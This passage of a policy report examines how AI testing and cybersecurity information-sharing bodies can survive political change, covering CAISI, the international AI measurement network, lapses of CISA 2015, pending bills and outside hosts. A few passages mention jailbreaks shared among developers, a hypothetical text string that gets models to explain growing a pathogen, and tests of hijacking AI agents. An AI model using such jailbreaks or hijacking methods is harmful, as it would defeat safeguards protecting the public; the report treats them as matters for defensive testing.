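These countries also belong to an international network, which they agreed to form in Seoul in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American institutes had done, and shifted the emphasis to technical methods that governments with different AI policies can still agree on.

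Members had tested AI agents together before the change. A joint exercise in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to AISI. Small differences in setup can change a result, and such exercises let institutes check whether they get the same score from the same model.

The network kept meeting under its new name, but its published work shifted towards agreeing on good practice. AISI reported on points of consensus in February 2026 and on the Seoul meeting in July. AISI's list of publications, which runs to late October, includes no further joint exercise by the whole network. Members may have run one that AISI didn't announce, but 15 months is a long gap when models change every few months.

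Joint testing continued between pairs of countries. The clearest example is the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which appeared on the same day as the account of the Seoul meeting. AISI also signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work on evaluation methods and share findings, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. Pairs can act faster than a network of ten members and share secrets more easily. The smaller institutes lose most from the shift to pairs, because they have fewer specialists and less access to unreleased models. A common exercise was one of their few chances to compare their methods with the British testers'.

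## Would writing the body into law protect it?

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing CAISI unilaterally. It would offer less protection against losing directors, small budgets or companies that stop cooperating, and it could also expire. CISA 2015, which protects companies that share threat information, has lapsed twice despite support from both parties, the Trump administration and the main business lobbies. In early December 2026 it was in force but due to expire on December 11.

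### What CISA 2015 protects

Suppose a bank discovers that attackers are reaching its payment system through a particular server, and it wants to warn a rival bank and the government. Its lawyers might object. Rivals who exchange information about their operations can face antitrust claims. A customer might sue over the network monitoring the bank used to trace the attack. A journalist could request the bank's report from the agency under public-records law. If the report drew on legal advice, the bank might also lose its privilege, the right to keep such advice out of court, by sharing the report with outsiders.

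CISA 2015 removes most of these worries. It shields companies from antitrust claims and other lawsuits over the monitoring and sharing it authorises, and it exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Sharing is voluntary, but companies must remove personal information first. A law firm's commentary, Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), adds that the act preserves privilege and overrides conflicting state law.

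The Department of Homeland Security also runs a system under the act that passes technical warnings between computers in real time. Most of the warnings come from government agencies. The department had begun building it under other legal powers, so the system could probably outlast the act.

Congress gave the act a ten-year life. Privacy was a leading concern in 2015, and an end date gave lawmakers a chance to see how the government handled the data companies sent it. Recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in breach of the act.

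### Two lapses and three extensions

| Period | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 30, 2025 | In force | Original ten-year term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed | Congress had not renewed it |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force | Stopgap funding law |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed | The stopgap ran out |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force | Annual spending law |
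| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force | September's stopgap law |

*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) gives the dates of the lapses and cites guidance from the agency CISA. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the latest extension.

Between October 1, 2025 and December 5, 2026, the act was out of force for about 45 days, or roughly a tenth of the time. The uncertainty was greater than that figure suggests, because each of the three extensions lasted less than eight months. Each was also a small part of a bill to fund the government, so companies' legal protection now depends on whether Congress can agree on a budget.

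The February law applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, so companies that had kept sharing through the lapses got their protection back. At the time, they could not have been sure they would.

### Did companies stop sharing?

The Congressional Research Service warned that without the act companies might share less information, leaving the government unsure what threats the country faced. It also said the market for cybersecurity services could collapse, because the act explicitly authorises one company to monitor and defend another's network. In May 2026, three months after the second lapse ended, it still described these effects as possibilities. There is no sign that the market collapsed during either lapse.

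Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an organisation through which companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal of the law. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations new to sharing, and that the fight over the law had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy.

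Daniel is only one witness, and companies that joined an alliance to share are probably the last to stop. But he wants Congress to renew the law, so he had no obvious motive to play down the damage. The effect on newcomers is much harder to check, because nobody can easily count the companies that would have started sharing under a more secure law.

Evidence for the act's importance is no better. It comes largely from trade associations that want a renewal and from lawyers who advise their members. The law firm Wiley credits the act with a stronger response to the Salt Typhoon intrusion into telecommunications companies. It cites a speech that Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, gave on October 16, 2025, during the act's first lapse. In the passage Wiley quotes, Leatherman thanks the companies for letting in the bureau's technical teams and does not mention the act.

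There appears to be no public count of what companies shared before and after the lapses. The government's automated system would be a poor source for one because most of its traffic comes from agencies. A drop in sharing in October 2025 would also be hard to attribute to the first lapse, because a partial government shutdown coincided with it and CIPAC's closure had already removed one form of legal cover. The second lapse lasted only from a Saturday to a Tuesday, so companies had little time to change anything.

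A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests why short lapses might have little effect. Suppose a company believes that one unprotected report in a thousand will lead to a lawsuit costing $5 million. The expected cost of each report is then $5,000. If the company is 90% sure that Congress will restore the protection retroactively, the expected cost falls to $500. At 50%, it is $2,500. Companies that expected Congress to restore the protection quickly therefore had much less reason to stop reporting than companies facing a permanent repeal would. Two brief lapses give little indication of what would happen if Congress let the act end for good.

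### How one chairman held up a popular law

Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the information sharing law. He wants an amendment that would bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He mainly objects to the agency CISA trying to influence how companies moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work had infringed on free speech and said it had ended the work anyway (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

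Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency. Peters has a point, because the act covers technical signs of an attack and has little to do with what people post. But Paul's tactic is ordinary, since a law that must be renewed gives a senator leverage to win something else. Limiting officials' contact with social media companies is also a legitimate goal for a senator.

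Paul has kept blocking the extension even though nearly everyone else involved wants one. Peters and a Republican, Mike Rounds, have proposed a ten-year extension without changes. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a renewal through 2035. Trump's own cyber officials, who share some of Paul's complaints about the agency's past, have asked Congress for a simple extension.

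Lewis thought the difficulty of passing American laws helps protect agencies from repeal, but the same difficulty makes a law with a sunset clause harder to renew. Its opponents only have to prevent a vote on renewal, rather than assemble a majority for repeal. Boin and colleagues found that sunset clauses had no significant effect on how long New Deal agencies lasted, but those agencies generally had buildings of their own and staff and clients to defend them. CISA 2015, by contrast, is a set of legal protections that stop covering new activity on the day the act expires.

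Business groups want to postpone the deadline by another decade. Thirty-five of them, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees on November 1, 2026. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have to share information faster too. "That speed depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides," they wrote. A hospital that wants to connect its systems to a sharing network has to write contracts, train staff and get its lawyers' approval, and it may reasonably hesitate if the legal basis expires in ten weeks.

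There is also a case for a shorter renewal. The act's definitions date from 2015 and do not mention AI. Daniel would like a medium-term extension that gives Congress time to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He thinks the present wording could already cover much of what companies need to share about AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in November 2026 that experts were less comfortable with the wording. They said the law's age made AI-specific threats hard to report and that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, as Bureaucracy Times noted.

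It looks safer for Congress to pass a long renewal first and amend it later. Congress can update definitions in any year, though it may be slow to do so without a deadline. If it keeps using the deadline to force an update, companies will keep losing protection whenever negotiations run late.

The House attached a ten-year extension to the annual defense bill it passed in July. The Senate's version does not include one, and negotiators had not publicly settled the matter by early December. Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that Democrats won both chambers in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored his ten-year bill. A long renewal therefore looks much more likely in 2027, but the law expires about three weeks before the new Congress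 meets.

### The bills to write CAISI into law

Unlike CISA 2015, CAISI has no end date, but no law requires it to exist. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write it into law. The bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and had support from both parties, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials. The executive branch has since given the center another name, so the name in the bill would be its fourth.

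The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Congress allowed the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the center had roughly $15 million that year including its loan. Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" for the work the bill would assign, and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want an argument about money to endanger the bill.

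Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee easily agreed that the center should exist but put off deciding how much it could spend and how many specialists it could have. Those two decisions will probably affect the center's testing more than the vote will.

Two broader proposals deal with the companies as well as the center.

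| Proposal | Main terms | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee's CAISI bill | Puts the center into statute and authorises $20 million a year | Through committee; no sign of a House vote |
| Great American AI Act | Does the same for the center, adds safety rules for advanced models, and blocks many state AI laws for three years | Circulated as a draft in June; no sign of a vote |
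| FRONTIER Act | Requires audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size | In the House since July 23; no sign of a vote |

Obernolte wrote the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as an attempt to codify existing federal programmes and involve many agencies in governing AI. Its block on state laws is the hardest part to win support for. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group that wants a stronger CAISI might therefore oppose the bill that would codify it, much as supporters of CISA 2015 have had to decide whether to accept Paul's speech amendment.

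Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act separates some of the draft's safety rules from the rest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards, so the states' role is still in dispute.

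Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Talks between Republican and Democratic senators had stalled by the end of that month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators would even introduce a bill before the election. Any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

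They may find it easier then. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation in October that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A party's senior member on a committee usually becomes its chair when that party takes control. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation much more likely after the election. On the early count he used, Democrats could have as many as 56 senators and 261 House members. They would still need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

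### What a statute could secure

The value of codifying CAISI depends on whether the law requires the commerce secretary to maintain a testing center ("shall") or only allows it ("may"). Section 871 gave homeland security secretaries similar discretion, which is why Noem could end CIPAC so easily.

| Component | What a statute could secure | What would remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | A duty to keep the center open | Repeal, or a sunset clause |
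| Mandate | Named subjects that it must test | Orders giving similar work to other agencies |
| Money | Permission to spend up to a set amount | The sum Congress actually provides |
| Staff | Power to hire specialists on special terms | Who leads them, and whether they stay |
| Company agreements | Clear authority to sign them | Companies' willingness, unless the law compels them |
| Data and tools | A duty to maintain tests | Access to the newest models |
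| Legal protections | Rules on confidentiality and liability | Other powers, such as export controls |
| Publication | A duty to report findings | Decisions to classify them |

Writing the center into law would not guarantee its funding. An authorisation is a law that sets up a programme and usually states how much money Congress may later give it. The money comes from a separate law, an appropriation, which Congress is supposed to pass every year. The House Science bill would authorise $120 million over six years, but if Congress kept appropriating $10 million a year, the center would get $60 million. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have authorised $600 million, and the center could still have received only $60 million.

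Congress gave CAISI money for 2026 without having authorised the center by name. An authorisation would still help, because it would give the center's supporters a figure to cite in budget talks. House rules also let members object to spending on programmes that no law authorises, although the House often waives those rules. But an authorisation alone would not pay the center's testers when the government's current funding runs out on December 11.

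CISA, the agency, shows the risk of relying on legal status. Congress established it by statute in 2018, but it has since lost about a third of its staff. Daniel said that it was sending out fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, now adds context to only some of the software flaws it catalogues. He blamed both changes on a shortage of staff and money. CISA 2015 was in force for most of that period, so companies were free to share information with the agency, but it had fewer people to read it.

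Agencies can also fail to carry out their legal duties. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but only after CISA issues a detailed rule. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and in late November 2026 the rule was still under review at the White House. The center could fall behind in the same way on a legal duty to test AI models, particularly if it lacked staff.

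A statute might help CAISI most with staffing, because permission to hire on special terms would make the center better able to compete for staff with the companies it tests. But a hiring cap written into law is harder to change than one set by a manager. If a new model required twice as many biologists, the center might have to wait for Congress to raise the cap.

A statute can't make a president choose a good director or listen to one. Congress could require certain qualifications, but a president could still leave the post to an acting official, as has been the case since July.

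A law that only establishes the center also cannot guarantee access to models. Congress would have to compel the companies to provide it, which would end the voluntary arrangement. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged senators to do so, arguing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that independent audits should be mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this. Its sponsors' summary lists audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, but not a duty to give government testers unreleased models.

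Compulsion would secure a minimum of cooperation, but it might discourage companies from giving more, such as a version of a model without its safeguards or an engineer's candid account of what went wrong. AI testing could combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, as the electricity sector does. However, so few companies develop advanced models that regulators could often guess who had made a report.

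If the House Science bill had been law since 2024, it would probably have changed little of what happened to CAISI. The commerce secretary never tried to close the institute. The White House could still have removed Collin Burns after four days, and the president could still have put the National Security Agency in charge of the cyber benchmark unless the law had reserved that work for CAISI. A duty to publish would have made the June 2026 halt harder to impose, but officials could have classified the reports. The law would have helped most in early 2025, when employees and companies had reason to fear that the institute would soon close. Lewis found that agencies with a statute face roughly half the risk of closure. That reassurance might have kept some people from leaving.

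### Should one government be able to bind the next?

Any law meant to carry a body through a change of government is open to a democratic objection, because voters who elect a new president or legislature expect policy to change. Trump promised lighter regulation of AI and won, and it is not obvious why civil servants chosen under Biden should have had legal protection while they pursued Biden's priorities. Protected officials might resist the new government. They would also hold secret information about the country's most powerful companies, which is a good reason to keep them answerable to someone voters can remove.

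Paul's campaign is a version of this objection. He thinks an agency misused its influence over private companies. A sunset clause lets an elected senator demand changes before the agency's partners get another ten years of protection. People who dislike his amendment might value the same power if an agency used threat reports to watch political opponents.

Elected legislators pass statutes, and a later Congress can repeal them. This only partly answers the objection, because repeal is so difficult in the United States that a brief majority can leave its preferences in law for decades.

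A better reply is that the ability to test models is separate from decisions about what to do with the results. Governments that disagree about regulation can all use an accurate account of what a model can do. The Trump administration came to office wanting to free AI from constraints, and 15 months later it needed people who could assess Mythos. If it had dismissed the testers in 2025, it would have had fewer choices in 2026. Officials who close a testing center also bind their successors, because the team can be ended with one signature but takes years to rebuild. Protecting the team leaves the next voters more options, including ignoring its findings.

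The separation is less clean than that suggests, because deciding whether testers spend the year on biological weapons, discrimination or Chinese propaganda is a political choice. If a new government drops work on fairness, the center's fairness specialists cannot simply become specialists in pathogens. A law that protected every existing project would therefore keep the old government's policy in place, but a law would have to protect more than the center's name to be useful.

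The objection is strongest against a law that fixes the center's priorities in detail, and fairly weak against one that requires a competent testing team, lets it hire, and makes it report to Congress. Ministers and presidents could still choose most of what the team tests, but if they stopped the testing altogether, they would have to explain why to legislators.

Such a law could require an independent assessment every five years and let the center continue unless Congress voted to end it. Elected politicians could still close the center, but they would have to do so openly, and a single committee chairman could not close it by declining to schedule a vote.

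## Can the technical work be kept outside government?

Much of the technical work can be kept outside government, but outside testers still depend on officials for classified intelligence and on AI developers for unreleased models. A statute would leave CAISI's staff and tests inside an agency whose leaders can change in a day. The alternative is to move the work to an organization that a new government does not run. Being run by such an organization allowed the MS-ISAC to survive the loss of its federal money, though most of its members left.

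Four designs are in use or under discussion: company-run groups, government contractors, freely published tools, and several organisations doing the same work.

### What AI developers share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading AI developers set up in 2023. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee in June, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the month CIPAC closed, they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes these as flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

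Suppose one developer finds a string of text that gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer can send the text to its rivals, which can block it the same day. No official has to approve the exchange or know about it.

The members pay for the Forum, so no agency can end it by cancelling an award. They also supply the information and presumably still own what they share, since the Forum says its system protects their intellectual property. The exchange could therefore continue as before even if the government withdrew from AI safety altogether.

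The effect of the exchange is harder to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has made their models safer. It gives no count of reports and no example of a flaw that a rival's warning helped fix. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, which matters because a jailbreak that works on six companies' models may well work on a seventh's.

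Officials are not party to the agreement, and Meserole's testimony suggests that they can miss important trends as a result. He argued that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a well-known software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so. The leading models scored around 80% in early 2026, and Mythos then reached 93%. Yet Meserole said that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been relatively low. The forecast was public, so secrecy was not the whole problem, but by then the companies had been sharing warnings with each other for a year.

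Developers can brief agencies separately. A Frontier Model Forum brief (May 2026) describes such exchanges as voluntary and often informal, and calls for clearer frameworks and protections. Meserole asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information they give an agency. A body that takes no federal money still needs the government to clarify its legal position.

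### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sharing a jailbreak is fairly easy to defend, because it does not affect prices or output. An agreement to delay new models is much harder to defend, even if the companies all sign because they fear what the models could do.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 tests that difference. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of coordinating to slow AI development at their paying subscribers' expense, according to KGTV's *Lawsuit accuses AI companies of making an illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid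 'Moat-Digging'*. Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) describes a narrower proposal in Congress.

The companies may need less than they are asking for. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave room for joint safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Lawyers had not settled the question by November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether current law was enough. CISA 2015 helps with warnings about cyberattacks but probably does little for a warning that a model has too much knowledge of pathogens.

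The uncertainty also applies to a more ambitious plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to create a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026).

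The companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms, as their model. FINRA can fine or expel a firm because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a federal commission supervises it. A private AI authority would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor. Developers could leave if its tests became inconvenient, or vote to make them easier.

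Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up an AI safety organization, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's story. The companies had at first wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for all the testing advanced models need. The group had not decided whether the new organization should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments.

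### New alliances for infrastructure

Infrastructure companies had more experience of working together, and two new groups appeared within 14 months of CIPAC's closure. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure began in February 2026 with nine founding members, including AT&T, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Southern Company, according to its announcement on Business Wire. It grew out of a more than decade-old working group of energy, finance and telecommunications executives, so it started with some trust already established.

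The Alliance is a nonprofit whose members supply the money and expertise. Its leaders told Cybersecurity Dive that they wanted to prepare for simultaneous emergencies, such as a hurricane during a major cyberattack. They planned a paper on how the sectors depend on each other and a national protocol for deciding who does what in a crisis. This work depends more on company engineers than on officials, and it could continue if CISA closed.

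The Center for Cross-Sector Coordination followed on April 9. Dave Wulf is its chief executive. Its executive director, Kelly Murray, later warned about federal control of ANCHOR-CI's membership. The center covers all 16 sectors and draws on member companies and sponsors, according to HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026). It plans to offer training, security tools and a network that connects operators with vetted suppliers. Suppliers can also join the center, so members will need to know who vets them and whether a sponsor's product can be rejected.

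Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that groups like the Alliance lack "sovereign intelligence feeds and antitrust immunity". They do lose the intelligence, because only government can tell a power company what its spies have learned about an attacker. It is doubtful that they lose antitrust immunity, since CIPAC's charter never gave it to companies.

The Alliance has shown that industry can convene people too. In July 2026, the Alliance and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began approaching more than 40 infrastructure companies about AI and cybersecurity, according to Webull's summary of a Reuters story. Few chief executives ignore a call from the head of the country's largest bank, but a small water utility is less likely to receive one, and the Alliance wants to select members that can contribute resources. It intends to consult smaller operators, but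 under CIPAC their sector council already had a standing place in the discussions.

### The catalogue that nearly lost its contract

A contractor can do technical work for government without being part of it. MITRE, for example, runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme under contract, with funding from CISA. The programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so a hospital can tell when its scanner, a software maker's repair notice and a government alert all refer to the same flaw.

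On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that funding for the CVE programme would lapse the next day, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The programme was 25 years old. Its contract was worth $57.8 million and included an option to extend it to March 16, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). CISA used the option that night, without any interruption to the service.

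Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said the problem was "a contract administration issue", not money. That is only slightly reassuring, because if he was right, slow paperwork brought the programme within hours of losing its contract even though nobody in government wanted to end it.

The published records were in little danger because anyone can download and copy them, but the system for adding new ones was more vulnerable. Many software makers assign numbers to flaws in their own products, but someone has to keep the numbering consistent, settle disputes and handle products that no such company covers.

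The scare prompted the European Union to launch its own vulnerability database and private firms to reserve blocks of CVE numbers for future flaws, according to daily.dev (2026). A blogger on Energy Central claimed that the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit set up to take over the programme, had lined up more than enough money but that CISA was campaigning to keep control.

CISA kept the CVE programme. The agency and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and unnamed sources said the programme had moved from discretionary funding to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The programme's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes cited by CSO Online. But the contract's terms remain unclear even to board members, so outsiders cannot check when the next deadline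 falls. The funding also still depends on Congress and CISA.

Supporters have since sought a firmer basis for the program. Nextgov's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) described a plan in June to write CISA's role into the annual defense bill. Arguments about the quality of the records have continued despite secure funding. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the records as their number surged. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not address how the records identify affected software.

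MITRE's employees are outside the civil service, so a federal hiring freeze or a purge of probationary staff does not directly affect them. But the programme, like the MS-ISAC, had only one paying customer. The MS-ISAC could start charging members, whereas a catalogue that everyone has to share would lose much of its value if only subscribers could use it.

### Research centers as outside assessors

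MITRE also operates federally funded research and development centers. These are private organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor and accept limits on working for anyone else. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed using such centers to check the government's tests of advanced AI.

The proposal responds to the double role that the Federation thinks Executive Order 14409 gives the National Security Agency, of setting the standard for advanced models and applying it. It has two parts:

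- The Department of Defense would designate qualified research centers as independent assessors of the standards for evaluating AI. Candidates include one of MITRE's centers, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses.
- NIST would consult the National Security Agency and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

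Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to the government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product before officials authorise its use.

The centers suit the job in two ways. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, so they could examine classified tests that the Frontier Model Forum could never see. Their agreements with sponsors also restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers and need not worry about losing a client if they find a serious flaw in a company's model.

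The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers both manageable. Time may be the harder problem, because an assessor who needed ten of the order's 30 days with a model would leave 20 for everyone else. Checking the tests before a model arrives would avoid most of the delay.

The centers would be independent of the developers but not of the government, because their government sponsor would pay them and control the classified tests. If a new administration dropped the arrangement, the assessors could move to other projects at the centers and keep their expertise, but they could not publish the tests or take them to a university. The CVE programme's near miss happened under a contract with one of the organisations on the Federation's list.

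### Tests that anyone can run

A later government can't withdraw a tool that has already been published. The UK AI Security Institute has published Inspect, its software for testing language models. Each test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, often with correct answers. A "solver" controls how the model works on the tasks, including which tools it can use, and a "scorer" grades the results. A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing a setting.

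The institute holds the copyright and the British government pays its developers, but the open-source licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software. If ministers closed the institute, a university could immediately continue developing it from its own copy. Outside researchers already contribute ready-made tests. CAISI's published software for testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents offers similar protection on a smaller scale.

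The code would survive, but it would need maintenance. Volunteers can do much of the updating needed when developers change how outside software connects to their models. Replacing tests that have become too easy requires paid specialists, who are scarce.

The most sensitive tests are the least suitable for publication. Published questions about making a pathogen more dangerous could guide an attacker, and a developer could train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Publishing is therefore a better way to protect the testing software than the questions.

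Inspect also doesn't give anyone access to an unreleased model. An outside researcher could test GPT-6.2 Astra only after its launch, with its safeguards on, whereas the British institute tested it earlier, with the model's cyber safeguards off. The gap is much smaller for models whose weights anyone can download, such as the leading Chinese ones. Researchers can run those on their own machines and remove the safeguards without asking the developer. CAISI's public reports in 2026 were mostly about such models, so outsiders could replace that part of its work most easily.

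### Several hosts for the same work

If three organisations can run the same tests, closing one does not end the testing. Suppose each host has a chance *q* of stopping for its own reasons during a four-year term, and there is also a chance *c* of a shock that stops them all. With *n* hosts, the chance that all testing stops is

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If *q* is 30% and *c* is 10%, both invented figures, a single host gives a 37% chance of losing the work. A second host reduces this to 18%, a third to about 12%, and a fourth to just under 11%. The chance never falls below 10%, however many hosts are added. After the second or third, making the hosts different from one another helps more than adding another of the same kind.

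In September 2026, the White House asked developers to hold back new models from British testers. This was close to a shared shock because the British institute, despite having its own government, budget and staff, relied on the same American developers as CAISI. A developer's own decision to stop sharing models would be just as hard to survive.

Duplication suits some kinds of work better than others. Two teams that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes, so a second evaluation is useful even when neither team is at risk of closure. Two rival catalogues of software flaws, however, could leave a hospital with two numbers for the same flaw. The CVE programme, which catalogues such flaws, therefore needs either a successor ready to take over or several hosts that agree on one numbering system.

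Using more hosts also costs more, because each needs its own specialists. With more copies in existence, the risk that someone will steal an unreleased model or a dangerous set of questions increases.

### What outside hosts still lack

The designs fail in different places, so a combination can cover more than any one of them.

| Design | Classified intelligence | Antitrust exposure | Dependence on tested companies | Power to convene |
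|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None of its own | Low for sharing flaws, high for agreeing on delays | Nearly total | Its members |
| Infrastructure alliances | Whatever agencies pass on | Moderate and uncertain | They do not test AI models | Strong among large companies |
| Federally funded research centers | Yes, with clearance | Low | For models, not for money | Mostly through their sponsor |
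| Published tools | None | Low | For unreleased models | None |
| Several hosts | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | The same few developers supply them all | Divided |

The need for intelligence is the clearest reason to keep some of the work in government or close to it. A private tester can establish that a model writes working attack code, but it usually cannot learn that a foreign intelligence service is already using the model against pipelines. Officials could share that information with outsiders who have security clearances, though a new administration can withdraw the clearances or stop the briefings.

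Private groups have found it easier to take over government's role as host than its role as a neutral party. Ben Flatgard, who chairs the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, said, "We need the government's help to be successful." The Center for Cross-Sector Coordination presents itself as a complement to federal efforts, and argued in HSToday that the many councils under ANCHOR-CI could make its cross-sector work more valuable. Both groups want officials in their meetings but cannot require them to attend.

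Developers control who can test their models, and this may be the hardest limit to remove without compelling them to give access. A company that dislikes one tester's findings can send its next model to another, and having several hosts makes that easier. The hosts could reduce the problem by agreeing to publish which models each received and when, so that outsiders would notice if a tester that had criticized a company stopped getting its models.
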